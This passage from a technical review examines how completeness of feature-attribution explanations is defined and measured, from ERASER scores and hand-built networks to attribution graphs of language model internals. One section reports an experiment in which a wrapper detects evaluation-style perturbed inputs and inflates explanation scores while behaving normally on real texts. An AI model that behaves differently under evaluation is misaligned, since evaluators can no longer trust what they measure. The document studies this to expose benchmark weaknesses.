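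Markus and colleagues conclude that attributions are partial explanations and therefore never complete. Attributions that satisfy the completeness axiom do let a reader compute the output at the one input they explain, by adding them to the output at the baseline, but not at any other input. The conclusion therefore depends on a strict reading of their definition, in which describing the "entire dynamic" must mean covering other inputs too.

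Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, describe a correct explanation as one that tells "nothing but the truth" and a complete explanation as one that tells "the whole truth". They distinguish reasoning-completeness, which is how fully an explanation describes the model's internal process, from output-completeness, which is how fully it accounts for the model's output. A simple model trained only to copy a network's predictions may have high output-completeness but no reasoning-completeness, since its training uses no information about how the network works. Output-completeness is also easy to achieve with a useless explanation, such as one that highlights the entire image. An explanation that highlights a single relevant pixel is correct but probably not output-complete.

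| Authors | Term | An explanation has the property in full if |
|---|---|---|
| Gilpin and colleagues | Completeness | People can use it to anticipate the model's behaviour in every situation |
| Markus and colleagues | Completeness (one half of fidelity) | It is enough to compute the output for a given input |
| Nauta and colleagues | Reasoning-completeness | It describes the model's entire internal process |
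| Nauta and colleagues | Output-completeness | It contains enough to account for the model's output |

None of these definitions requires the attributions to sum to a particular value. They also differ, so a claim that nobody can measure completeness may be true under one and false under another.

### Are the metrics really missing?

Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, list three main limitations of current evaluation: the neglect of completeness, causality and novelty. They write that existing techniques don't let users find out whether they have received the full explanation or whether a better one exists. They take their concept of completeness from Gilpin and colleagues and don't count how many studies measured it.

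The tests that Yang and colleagues review support the complaint. A typical test masks the features that an explanation highlights and treats a larger change in the prediction as a sign of a more faithful explanation. In the running example, masking features 1 and 2 lowers the output from 5 to 0. A list that omits feature 3 therefore gets the best possible result, and adding feature 3 can't improve it.

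Markus and colleagues report finding no metric for the completeness of attributions. Zhou, Gandomi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations*, find that metrics for attributions mostly assess soundness, and they call for more work on completeness. Their review is only partly independent evidence of this gap, because it uses Markus and colleagues' definitions of completeness and soundness to classify much of the same literature.

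The reviews by Markus and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues both list sensitivity-n under soundness. Markus and colleagues add that the property is also known as completeness or summation-to-delta, which is true only when n equals the number of features. They write both that completeness has no metric and that a testable property called completeness exists. Both statements can be true because "completeness" means coverage in the first and the arithmetic sum in the second. Zhou and colleagues also find it unclear how sensitivity-n could be used to compare methods. That is a fair criticism of the exact property, which almost every method fails, but Ancona and colleagues introduced the sensitivity-n score to make such comparisons.

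Sensitivity-n does not fit perfectly under soundness either, because a violation can involve an omission. The vector (5, 0, 0) violates sensitivity-1 partly because it assigns zero to feature 2, although removing that feature lowers the output by 4.

The choice of category matters more for two other tests. One trains a simple model to imitate the original and counts how often their predictions agree. Markus and colleagues treat the result as a measure of soundness, and Zhou and colleagues as a measure of soundness and clarity. Nauta and colleagues classify it as output-completeness and argue convincingly that it does not measure correctness, because two models can agree on every prediction but compute them in different ways.

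The other test comes from the paper that introduced LIME. "Why Should I Trust You?" measures the share of truly important features that an explanation recovers, which is a direct measure of coverage in units of features. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless list it as a metric of soundness. Nauta and colleagues place the same paper among the tests on transparent models, which they say measure both correctness and reasoning-completeness. So at least one metric that Zhou and colleagues call for was already in their own review, listed under soundness.

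Nauta and colleagues reviewed 361 papers that appeared at twelve large conferences between 2014 and 2020. Among the papers that introduced an explanation method and tested it quantitatively, the two properties tested most often were output-completeness and coherence, which is agreement with what people already know and expect.

Reasoning-completeness is measured much less often. Researchers mostly discuss it qualitatively when comparing types of explanation. Only two kinds of quantitative test in the review address it, and the review lists 25 papers that used either one. Some of these papers explain a model simple enough to read, such as a small decision tree, and check the explanation against it. Others build an artificial dataset in which only certain features are useful, for example pictures of flowers that differ only in the colour of one part, and check whether the explanation identifies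 those features. The artificial data show which features matter but not how the model combines them. The test also works only if the model has learned what the designers intended, so Nauta and colleagues advise reporting the model's accuracy.

Both tests need a model whose reasons the researchers know beforehand. The literature lacks a measure of coverage for ordinary trained models, whose reasons are unknown.

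### A review that merges completeness into fidelity

The largest recent review, *Unifying VXAI* by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues at DFKI (2026), no longer treats completeness as a separate category. They collected 362 publications that proposed metrics and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. They assign 18 of the groups fully to fidelity, which in their scheme includes both correctness and completeness. They grant that the two differ in principle, since a heat map may show only one of several relevant regions, or all of them along with irrelevant ones. But they argue that either map misrepresents the model, and that in practice it is hard to evaluate one fault without the other.

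The review's scheme uses "coverage" to mean whether a method supplies an explanation for every input or output, not whether an explanation includes all of the model's reasons. A set of decision rules lacks this kind of coverage if some patients match none of the rules. A method that draws a heat map for any picture has it, even if every map omits most of what the model used. Only two of the 41 groups measure it, so a search of the review for "coverage" will find very little about omitted reasons.

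*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) condenses the twelve properties of Nauta and colleagues to four (robustness, fidelity, compactness and homogeneity), and completeness is not one of them. Shanklin and colleagues note that some authors use completeness as a synonym for faithfulness.

The merger is reasonable when nobody knows the model's reasons, but it hides a difference that matters to users. Suppose a model uses ten features. Explanation A lists only five of them, and explanation B lists all ten plus ten that the model ignores. A has no wrong entries but misses half of the features, while B finds all of them but half of its entries are wrong. The harmonic mean, the usual way to combine the share of correct entries with the share of features found, is 0.67 for both.

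Subhash and colleagues describe people who would prefer one explanation over the other. A loan applicant who plans to act on the listed features needs every entry to be right, because acting on a wrong one wastes effort, and so should prefer A. A scientist studying a model of protein interactions should prefer B, because expert knowledge can help remove wrong entries, but the scientist may miss a discovery if a feature is omitted. Neither of them can tell from a single fidelity score which explanation to use.

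### Why coverage is hard to measure

Coverage is the number of things the model used that the explanation names, divided by the total number of things the model used. Researchers can estimate the numerator by removing each named feature and checking whether the output changes. The denominator requires a full list of what the model used, which the explanation was supposed to provide.

Experiments don't settle whether an explanation omits features the model used. When features can substitute for each other, removing the ones it doesn't name one at a time doesn't change the output, so they all look irrelevant. Keeping only the named features tests whether they are enough to produce the output. But if either of two features is enough and both are present, an explanation that names only one passes this test, whether or not the model also used the other.

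Coverage is hard to measure even though a developer has every parameter and can record every operation. Gilpin and colleagues are right that this record leaves nothing out, but it consists of billions of multiplications and additions, while explanations are given in terms of words, pixels or risk factors. To count how many of the model's reasons an explanation covers, someone must first group the operations into reasons, and that grouping is itself an explanation. If we trusted it, we could give it to the user directly. If it came from another attribution method, the score would only measure how well the two methods agree.

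Transparent models avoid the problem because the features they use can be read from the model itself. In the decision-tree experiment of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, the attributions were in the wrong units, but the list of pixels that the tree had tested was correct, and a coverage score would have needed only that list. However, the result applies to small trees. An explanation method that recovers every feature a tree uses may still miss some in a network with millions of parameters.

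### A rule against leaving reasons out

Regulation B, which implements the American Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applies to all credit, commercial as well as personal. It requires lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the denial, a duty that Shanklin and colleagues describe as current law in 2026. Under the official interpretations of the regulation, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a lender who uses a scoring system may give only reasons that relate to factors the system actually scored. The lender must also include every factor that was a principal reason for the denial.

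These requirements closely match two ideas in Nauta and colleagues. The ban on unscored factors requires nothing but the truth, and the ban on omissions requires the whole truth, at least about the principal reasons. The notice can therefore leave out factors with small effects. The same guidance says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. If one or two factors caused most of the lowering of the score, a short notice covers nearly all of it. If thirty factors contributed equally, four reasons would cover about 13% of the total, and it would be hard to say which factors were principal.

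With a traditional scorecard, a lender can check a notice for omissions because the card lists every factor the model uses. The applicant earns points for each factor, the points add up to the score, and the lender can see where the applicant lost the most.

A model with interactions has no such list. The earlier credit notice based on Shapley values listed neither the short credit history nor the heavy credit use. That is an omission if factors are ranked by the effect of correcting each one alone, but not if they are ranked by Shapley value. Whether the lender has left out a principal reason therefore depends on which ranking a regulator accepts.

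## Tests of whether an explanation leaves anything out

Nobody has a full list of the features an ordinary neural network used to make a prediction, so tests for omissions work indirectly. Some remove the features listed in an explanation and check whether the prediction changes. Others use a model or dataset whose relevant features are known beforehand. Still others measure how much of a model's accuracy can be recovered from the explanation alone.

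### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced a benchmark of seven text datasets, including film reviews and yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. In each dataset, people marked passages that support the correct answer. The benchmark also has two scores that don't depend on these marks. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the text x, and let r be the words that an explanation selects. The scores are

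comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the removal effect of the selected words. DeYoung and colleagues use it to check whether the explanation selected all the features needed for the prediction, so a high value is good. For sufficiency, a low value is good, because the selected words should be enough to produce the prediction.

A method that gives every word a number needs a cut-off to select words. DeYoung and colleagues averaged both scores over several cut-offs, from the top 1% to the top 50% of words. The table shows their results for film reviews, using a classifier built on the language model BERT. The last column shows how well each ranking matches the passages people marked, where 1 is a perfect match.

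| Words ranked by | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Match with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Random numbers | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME found the words that most affected the model's output, while the attention weights came closest to the words people had marked. Matching those marks makes an explanation plausible but doesn't show that the model used the marked words.

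Comprehensiveness is a drop in probability, so a score of 0.187 doesn't mean that the explanation covers 19% of the model's reasons. The highest possible score depends on the model. If a two-class model is certain about a review and gives each class 50% for an empty text, removing every word gives a score of only 0.5. The score is also uninformative for weak models. On clinical trial reports, where the classifier performed poorly, all four rankings scored between −0.002 and 0.046.

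Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are still in use, and not only for text. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, rank the features of medical records by comparing altered records that flip a model's decision with altered records that don't. As evidence that this ranking is more faithful than existing ones, they report that it improves both scores on a diabetes dataset and a heart disease dataset.

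### Features that back each other up

The function f = max(x₁, x₂) outputs 1 at (1, 1). With a zero baseline, removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, and removing both brings it to 0. An explanation that names only feature 1 has a perfect sufficiency score of 0, because feature 1 alone keeps the output at 1. Someone who then checks for omissions by removing feature 2 will see no change and conclude that the explanation was right to leave it out.

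Comprehensiveness does penalize the explanation in this case. Removing feature 1 leaves the output at 1, so the explanation scores 0, the worst possible value. But an explanation that named only an irrelevant feature would also score 0, and the score doesn't show which feature is missing.

The two scores swap roles when the function is a product. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), an explanation that names only feature 1 gets a perfect comprehensiveness of 1, because removing feature 1 brings the output to 0. Sufficiency reveals the omission of feature 2, because keeping only feature 1 also gives an output of 0.

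An explanation can get the best possible score on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness and still omit a relevant feature. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least two of its three features are on and 0 otherwise, and the input has all three on. An explanation that names features 1 and 2 is sufficient, because those two alone keep the output at 1. It is also fully comprehensive, because removing them leaves only feature 3, and the output drops to 0. But it omits feature 3, which has the same role in the model as the other two.

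| Model, with all features on | Features named | Sufficiency (0 is best) | Comprehensiveness (1 is best) | Feature left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(x₁, x₂) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| max(x₁, x₂) | 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | none |
| x₁·x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| At least two of three | 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Proving that a feature plays no part in a prediction requires showing that removing it never changes the output, whatever other features are missing. With N features, this takes up to 2^(N−1) comparisons for each one. An explanation that scores perfectly on both tests has been checked against only two of the possible removals.

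### Raising the score without changing the explanation

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that a developer can greatly raise a model's comprehensiveness score without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary texts. They put a trained classifier inside a wrapper with a second network, which recognises whether a text is a normal review, only the words that the explanation selected, or a review with those words removed. The wrapper sends normal reviews to the original classifier. For the other two kinds of text, it returns a probability for the class that the classifier would have predicted, which is 0 if the selected words are missing and 1 if only those words are present.

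When the explanation was the top 10% of words in a film review, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89 and of LIME from 0.38 to 0.82. It raised the score of randomly chosen words from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's score without the wrapper. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 92.4 throughout.

An honest developer would not ship such a wrapper, but the experiment shows that comprehensiveness depends on how a model treats texts with missing words, which may be unrelated to how it treats normal texts. This makes it risky to compare the scores of different models. It is safer to compare explanation methods on one model, because Hsia and colleagues had to train a new wrapper for each combination of model and method.

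### Accuracy as a stand-in for the list of reasons

Comprehensiveness applies to a single prediction, whereas *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures omissions over a whole dataset. The paper treats missing features and wrongly included features as separate errors. Its soundness score is the share of the total attribution that belongs to features the model uses. Completeness, in its sense, is the share of the model's predictive information that lies in features with positive attributions.

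Since nobody knows which features the model really uses, Li and colleagues assume that if a model is more accurate with one set of features than with another, the first set contains more predictive information. For coverage, their procedure is:

1. Limit the attributions of each image to the range from 0 to 1, with negative values set to 0.
2. Choose a threshold, starting at 0.9, and remove every pixel whose attribution is above it.
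3. Fill the gaps by interpolating from the surrounding pixels and adding noise, so that the pictures look less artificial.
4. Record how far the model's accuracy over the whole dataset falls, then lower the threshold by 0.1 and repeat.

If one method's map causes a larger drop than another's, fewer predictive features were left in the image, so the method has higher coverage. The drop is only useful for comparing methods. A drop of 0.4 doesn't mean that the map covers 40% of the predictive features.

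Soundness requires the opposite procedure:

1. Start with blank pictures and insert the 2% of pixels with the highest attributions.
2. Add another 1% at a time and measure the accuracy after each step.
3. If the accuracy rises by less than one percentage point, count the new pixels as wrongly attributed.
4. When the accuracy reaches a chosen level, divide the attribution of the remaining, useful pixels by that of all the pixels inserted so far.

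Li and colleagues applied both procedures to the image classifier VGG16, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the smooth region of the picture with the greatest effect on the output, had high coverage. GradCAM, which builds a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, had high soundness, as did IBA, which restricts the information flowing through a hidden layer to find what the prediction needs. No method was best on both measures. Li and colleagues recommend Extremal Perturbation for uses such as clinical medicine, where missing a feature is the more serious error, and GradCAM or IBA for uses where including a false one is more serious.

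They also tested three ways of averaging Integrated Gradients over noisy copies of the input. All three improved soundness, but only the plain average, SmoothGrad, improved coverage. Averaging therefore mostly removes false attributions and does little to find features that Integrated Gradients missed.

The trade-off between methods comes partly from how they are measured. In the max example, inserting feature 1 raises the output to 1 and inserting feature 2 afterwards changes nothing, so the soundness procedure would count feature 2 as wrongly attributed. A map that covers both features therefore loses soundness, even though feature 2 backs up feature 1.

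The coverage score is also easy to raise. A map with the value 1 at every pixel removes the entire picture at every threshold, so the score needs to be read together with soundness. In one check, Li and colleagues add 0.6 to every pixel of a map. This adds no information about the model, but more pixels exceed each threshold, so the score can rise. They describe extra attribution on irrelevant features as an improvement in completeness, but by their own definition, a map that already contains every predictive feature has a completeness of 1, which can't improve.

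Li and colleagues' assumption about accuracy is harder to defend when features interact, because it gives each feature a fixed amount of information. For the output of x₁·x₂ + x₃·x₄ with all features on, keeping features 3 and 4 gives 1 and keeping 1 and 3 gives 0, so feature 4 must carry more information than feature 1. But keeping features 1 and 2 gives 1 and keeping 2 and 4 gives 0, so feature 1 must also carry more than feature 4, which is a contradiction. Averaging over thousands of pictures may soften such conflicts, and they conjecture, but don't prove, that the assumption holds for fully trained models.

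### A network built by hand

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, show that a network trained on a dataset with planted features may ignore some of them. They trained a network on two pictures, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge, and it learned to tell the pictures apart perfectly. It was still right every time when shown only the objects near the edge, but did no better than guessing when shown only the central objects. An explanation that omitted the central objects would have been correct, but a test based on the dataset's design would have marked it as incomplete.

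Zhang and colleagues therefore set all the weights themselves. Their main network receives a picture with patches in four colours on a dark grey background, counts the pixels of each patch colour and returns the most common one. The correct attribution is 1 for each pixel of the winning colour, −1 for each pixel of another patch colour and 0 for the background. After scaling a method's attributions to lie between −1 and 1, they compute recall, the share of the correct attribution that the map recovers, which directly measures coverage. They also compute precision, the share of the map that falls on relevant pixels, and combine the two in an F1 score. A method fails if its F1 score is below 0.5.

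DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong, so it passed only when the test ignored signs. Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed when the baseline was the true background colour but failed when it was black, though the two colours are barely distinguishable. GradCAM, IBA and Extremal Perturbation, which report only positive evidence, all had good recall on the pixels of the winning colour. Extremal Perturbation had low precision because its smooth regions also included irrelevant pixels.

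Zhang and colleagues also used the known answer to check the sensitivity-n score and two scores that insert or delete pixels in order of attribution. They ranked eight attribution methods by each score and correlated each ranking with the ranking by F1. One version of the network behaves unpredictably on any colour outside the planned ones, including the black that the scores use for removed pixels, which imitates a trained network's response to unfamiliar inputs. A second version is meant to lack this behaviour.

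The correlations that the paper reports don't follow from the rankings printed in its appendix:

| Score | Unpredictable network, reported | Unpredictable network, from the printed rankings | Other network, reported | Other network, from the printed rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | −0.36 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | −0.19 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

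Five of the six reported figures are within 0.01 of the correlations between the other three rankings and the sensitivity-n ranking, so the calculation probably used the wrong column as its reference. The corrected figures support the paper's main conclusion more strongly, because none of the three scores identified the better methods once unfamiliar colours disturbed the network. But they remove the apparent advantage of sensitivity-n. The two networks aren't fully comparable, since the F1 ranking counts only positive pixels for the first and all relevant pixels for the second. With only eight methods, a correlation of 0.43 is weak evidence of agreement.

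In a simpler setting, a network counts white pixels on a black background and returns the remainder after division by 30. The sensitivity-n ranking had a reported correlation of 1.00 with the known answer, which matches the printed rankings. Removing 30 white pixels doesn't change the network's output, so ordinary removal effects would be misleading. Zhang and colleagues instead removed one extra pixel at a time and counted how often the output changed, which gives the number of white pixels removed. This count is additive and black is the correct baseline, so the conditions were ideal for the score. These conditions are rare in trained networks.

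### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) trains networks on a controlled dataset of 50 artificial bird species, with 50,000 training images and 500 test images. Each species has a unique combination of beak (4 types), eyes (3), feet (4), tail (9) and wings (6). Some training images show birds with missing parts, and these are labelled with every species that matches the remaining parts. A bird without a beak is therefore a familiar input for these networks, unlike a photograph with blanked-out pixels.

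To compare different kinds of explanation, Hesse and colleagues first convert each one into a list of important parts. A heat map, for example, names a part if the part holds at least a certain percentage of the total attribution. Their completeness score combines four checks:

- **Known parts.** The list should include a set of parts that is enough to identify the species.
- **Preservation.** Keeping only the listed parts should leave the prediction unchanged.
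- **Deletion.** Removing the listed parts should change the prediction.
- **Distraction.** The list should not include irrelevant parts.

For the first check, Hesse and colleagues work out every set of parts that identifies the species. The score is the largest share of any one set that the explanation's list includes. Suppose the tail and wings identify a species, and so do the beak, eyes and feet. A list with the tail and wings scores 2/2 = 1. A list with the tail and beak scores 1/2, because it has half of the first set and a third of the second.

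This check accepts any set of parts that identifies the bird, so unlike the two-picture experiment, it doesn't assume that the network learned one particular rule. But it only measures whether the list is sufficient, so a list with the tail and wings gets the full score even if the network also uses the beak, eyes and feet. The deletion check can detect this omission, because the remaining three parts still identify the bird and the prediction should not change.

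Such redundancy must be common in the dataset. Hesse and colleagues drew the 50 species at random from 2,592 possible combinations of parts. For roughly 40% of species drawn this way, no other species has both the same tail and the same wings. Training on birds with missing parts also teaches a network to use whatever parts are left.

### Do these results carry over?

Attribution methods are supposed to work for a whole class of models, so a failure on one hand-built network is enough to refute that claim. A pass is much weaker evidence that a method works. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one, and they tested only images and no transformers.

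Li and colleagues found that the ranking of attribution methods can change completely between ordinary pictures and pictures with planted features. They added number-shaped watermarks to the small photographs in CIFAR-100, with each watermark revealing the picture's new label. A network trained on the watermarked pictures was 99.4% accurate, compared with 70.4% on the originals. GradCAM did better than Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP on the original photographs but worse on the watermarked ones. They scored the methods by removing pixels, which has its usual weaknesses, but they used the same score for both datasets.

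The shape of the planted features also affects how well a method scores. Li and colleagues made two simple attribution methods, one for square watermarks and one for stripes across the picture. Each scored more than 0.9 on the dataset it was made for and at most 0.6 on the other, on a measure of how much of the attribution falls on the watermark.

Extremal Perturbation included most of the relevant features along with irrelevant ones in both the hand-built network and VGG16, and IBA was precise in both. GradCAM's blurry maps had lower precision in the hand-built network, but it was among the soundest methods on VGG16. The two studies share several authors and use different measures of precision, so the agreement on Extremal Perturbation and IBA is only modest evidence that findings transfer between settings.

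### Concepts that recover the accuracy

Explanations can also use concepts, such as "striped" or "has wheels", instead of pixels. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) measure how much of a network's accuracy a set of concepts can recover. They treat the network's own accuracy as the total, so they can measure completeness without a list of the network's reasons.

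They cut the network at one of its later layers and represent each concept as a direction in that layer's activations. An input's score for a concept measures how far its activations point in that direction, with small values set to 0. A small additional network, g, learns to reconstruct the layer's activations from the concept scores alone, and the rest of the original network then makes its prediction from the reconstruction. The completeness score is

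(accuracy with the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

Suppose a network sorts pictures into ten equally common classes with 90% accuracy, and its accuracy falls to 74% when it can use only the concept scores. Guessing would give 10%, so the completeness score is (74 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.8.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues show why a set of concepts needs a joint score, using a model that outputs whether an odd number of its m features are on. Each feature is on with probability 0.5, independently of the others. Knowing all but one of the features doesn't help predict the output, so a set of m − 1 concepts scores 0 and the full set of m scores 1. Counting concepts would give the smaller set a coverage of (m − 1)/m.

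If two concepts always occur together and the network uses both, either one alone recovers the full accuracy and scores 1, even though the other is left out. A concept that the network doesn't use can also score well if it is strongly associated with one that it does use, because g can learn the association. A high score therefore shows that the concepts are sufficient to predict the label, but not that they include everything the network used.

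Yeh, Kim and colleagues divide the score among the concepts using Shapley values, which they call ConceptSHAP. The values add up to the score of the whole set, so the arithmetic rule of completeness applies to a measure of coverage. But the values don't distinguish redundancy from joint need. Two concepts with a combined score of 1 get 0.5 each whether they duplicate each other or are useful only together.

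Comparing accuracy can also miss disagreements between a network and its reconstruction. If both are right on 90% of pictures, the score is 1, but they can make mistakes on different pictures and so give different answers on up to 20% of them.

For the simplest case, one yes-or-no concept and a model with two possible outputs, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves a formula that doesn't require training g. It gives the accuracy with the concept, measured against the model's own outputs, as the accuracy of guessing the model's more common answer when the concept is present, and likewise when it is absent. If the concept is present in half of the inputs, and the model answers "yes" for 90% of these and 20% of the others, guessing "yes" when the concept is present and "no" when it is absent gives an accuracy of (90% + 80%)/2 = 85%. With many concepts, training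 g can take a long time, and a low score may mean that g learned badly.

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) advises users whose concepts get a low score to label more concepts that might be relevant to the model. A low score does not show which reasons are missing.

### Complete evidence from several models

People sometimes need every relevant passage in a document, not just enough to justify a decision. *When Sufficient is not Enough* (Beckh and Rüping, 2025) gives the example of revising a technical standard to cover new technologies, which requires finding every passage that needs to change. The paper calls a set of passages sufficient if it justifies a prediction on its own, and complete if it contains all the text in the document that supports the prediction.

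One test of whether an explanation leaves anything out used hospital records, where a model assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to a discharge summary. For some records, human experts had marked all the text that supports each code, about three times as much as in the records where they marked only enough to justify it. The test used only codes with more than one supporting passage, which left 17 cases.

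Beckh and Rüping expected any single model to find only part of the evidence, because a classifier needs only enough cues to tell the codes apart. Equally accurate models can rely on different cues, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. They therefore took ten models that differed only in their random starting weights and combined the words with high attributions from each. They did this with models whose training discouraged them from relying on irrelevant words, and again with models that also learned from evidence people had marked.

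| Training | Result | Best single model | Best model for each case | All ten models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without marked evidence | Recall | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Without marked evidence | Precision | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| With marked evidence | Recall | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| With marked evidence | Precision | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.57 |

Recall is the share of the marked words that the models found, and precision is the share of the found words that the experts had marked. Combining the models raised recall by about 0.25 but lowered precision. Recall can't fall when models are combined, because the combined list contains every word that any of them found. The middle column gives a fairer comparison, using whichever model did best on each case. Picking that model requires the marked evidence, but the comparison shows that most of the gain comes from using the right model for each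 case, and only about 0.06 from combining lists.

Beckh and Rüping also tried to recover precision by using only models that were confident in the code. This brought no clear benefit, because nearly all ten models remained until the required probability reached 0.8, and recall began to fall at about 0.7. Combining the models from both kinds of training didn't help either.

These figures measure how much of the evidence in the document the models found, not how much of a model's reasons the explanation captures. Suppose a record mentions a disease twice, in different words, and a model uses only the first mention. An explanation that lists only that mention has a recall of about 0.5 but covers everything the model used. If a second model uses the other mention, the two explanations together give a medical coder the full evidence, but the combined list is wrong about either model. With the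 max function, a single model has both features available, so an explanation that lists only one would leave something out. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because Beckh and Rüping compared the attributions with human marks and didn't test which words each model depended on.

Combining models doesn't guarantee full coverage of the document either. For a code describing a nerve tissue tumour, the experts had marked the phrase "glomus vagale tumor". Nearly all the models picked out related medical terms, but none picked out "tumor", and recall was 0.18. Beckh and Rüping suggest that the word appears in too many contexts to help a model choose between codes. In several other cases the models found supporting passages that the experts had missed, which accounts for part of the apparent loss of precision.

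## Completeness scores for explanations of language model internals

Researchers who study how language models work attribute a model's behavior to its internal parts instead of to input words. They still need to know whether the attributions add up to the behavior being explained and whether anything is missing.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in layers. Most layers contain attention heads, which copy information between token positions, and a small network called an MLP, which transforms the information at each position. A circuit is a subset of these components that researchers say carries out a particular task. A circuit can also consist of learned features instead of heads, where each feature is a direction in the model's activations that a second network has found. Ideally, each feature has a recognisable meaning, such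 as "this word starts with D".

### Breaking the circuit and the model in the same place

In 2022 Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. It completes sentences like "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom handed the bill to" with "Anna". *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* states their criteria in symbols. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F a measure of how well a set of components does the task when all the others are removed. The circuit is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M). It is complete, in the sense of Wang and colleagues, if

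F(C without K) ≈ F(M without K)

for every part K of the circuit. Faithfulness is the special case where K is empty.

If a circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same part from both the circuit and the model should reduce their performance equally. A circuit that includes only one of two attention heads that back each other up can still be faithful, but removing that head makes the circuit fail while the model still works, so comparing the two reveals the omission.

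GPT-2 small has such redundancy. Some heads start supplying the name only when researchers remove the heads that normally do. To meet the criterion, a circuit must include these backup heads and any that would take over if those were removed too. It is debatable whether they belong in an explanation of an ordinary sentence, on which they do little. The criterion includes them because it tests how the model behaves with parts removed.

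Checking the criterion fully is impractical because a circuit of 26 heads has 2^26 subsets, about 67 million, and each one requires running the damaged circuit and the damaged model on many sentences. Researchers therefore try a sample of subsets or search for ones with a large mismatch. A mismatch proves that the circuit is incomplete, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is complete. The method of removal also matters. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Miller and colleagues showing that seemingly minor changes in how components are removed can change faithfulness scores a lot.

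### Graphs that add up by construction

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trace how much each component contributes to later components on a single prompt and draw the result as an attribution graph.

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so "Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models" first trains a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. Each of its learned features reads the model's activations at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. Training penalises activating many features at once. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

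Because of these errors, when the transcoder replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. To explain one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back whatever each reconstruction missed and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. The corrected model then produces exactly the original output on that prompt.

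The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active learned features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the candidate next tokens. The edge from a learned feature s to a later node t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the slope of t's input with respect to it. This is Gradient × Input, applied inside the model. Fixing the attention patterns and normalisation factors makes everything between two nodes linear, so the incoming edges add up to t's total input. Once that total is above a threshold, a learned feature's activation equals it. If a transcoder had a bias, it would count as one more input, but the encoder that Ameisen and colleagues use has none.

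Arithmetic completeness therefore holds at every node. The edges also satisfy a limited form of sensitivity-n for every n. Setting any group of a node's direct inputs to zero while holding the others fixed lowers the node's total input by exactly the sum of that group's edges.

Neither fact reflects the quality of the explanation, because the error nodes are defined as whatever the learned features miss. A transcoder with no learned features would also produce a graph that adds up, made only of tokens, error nodes and outputs. The important measure is how much of the influence comes from error nodes, since nobody can interpret them.

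### Two scores and a small graph

Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a replacement score and a completeness score, called graph completeness below to distinguish it from the arithmetic property. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write out the formulas. Both scores divide the absolute size of each edge by the total for all edges into the same node, so that every node's incoming shares sum to 1. If Â is the matrix of these shares, the influence of one node on another along paths of any length is

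B = Â + Â² + Â³ + …

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output t that starts at the tokens:

replacement = Σ_e B(t, e), summed over the tokens e

The rest starts at error nodes. Graph completeness is a weighted average over the nodes v that have inputs:

graph completeness = Σ_v B(t, v) · f_v / Σ_v B(t, v)

Here f_v is the share of v's input that comes from anything other than error nodes, and the output itself has weight 1.

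Take a graph with one token, two learned features P and Q, and one output:

| Node | Incoming edges | Total input | Share not from error nodes | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 from the token, 1 from an error node | 5 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Q | 3 from P, 1 from an error node | 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
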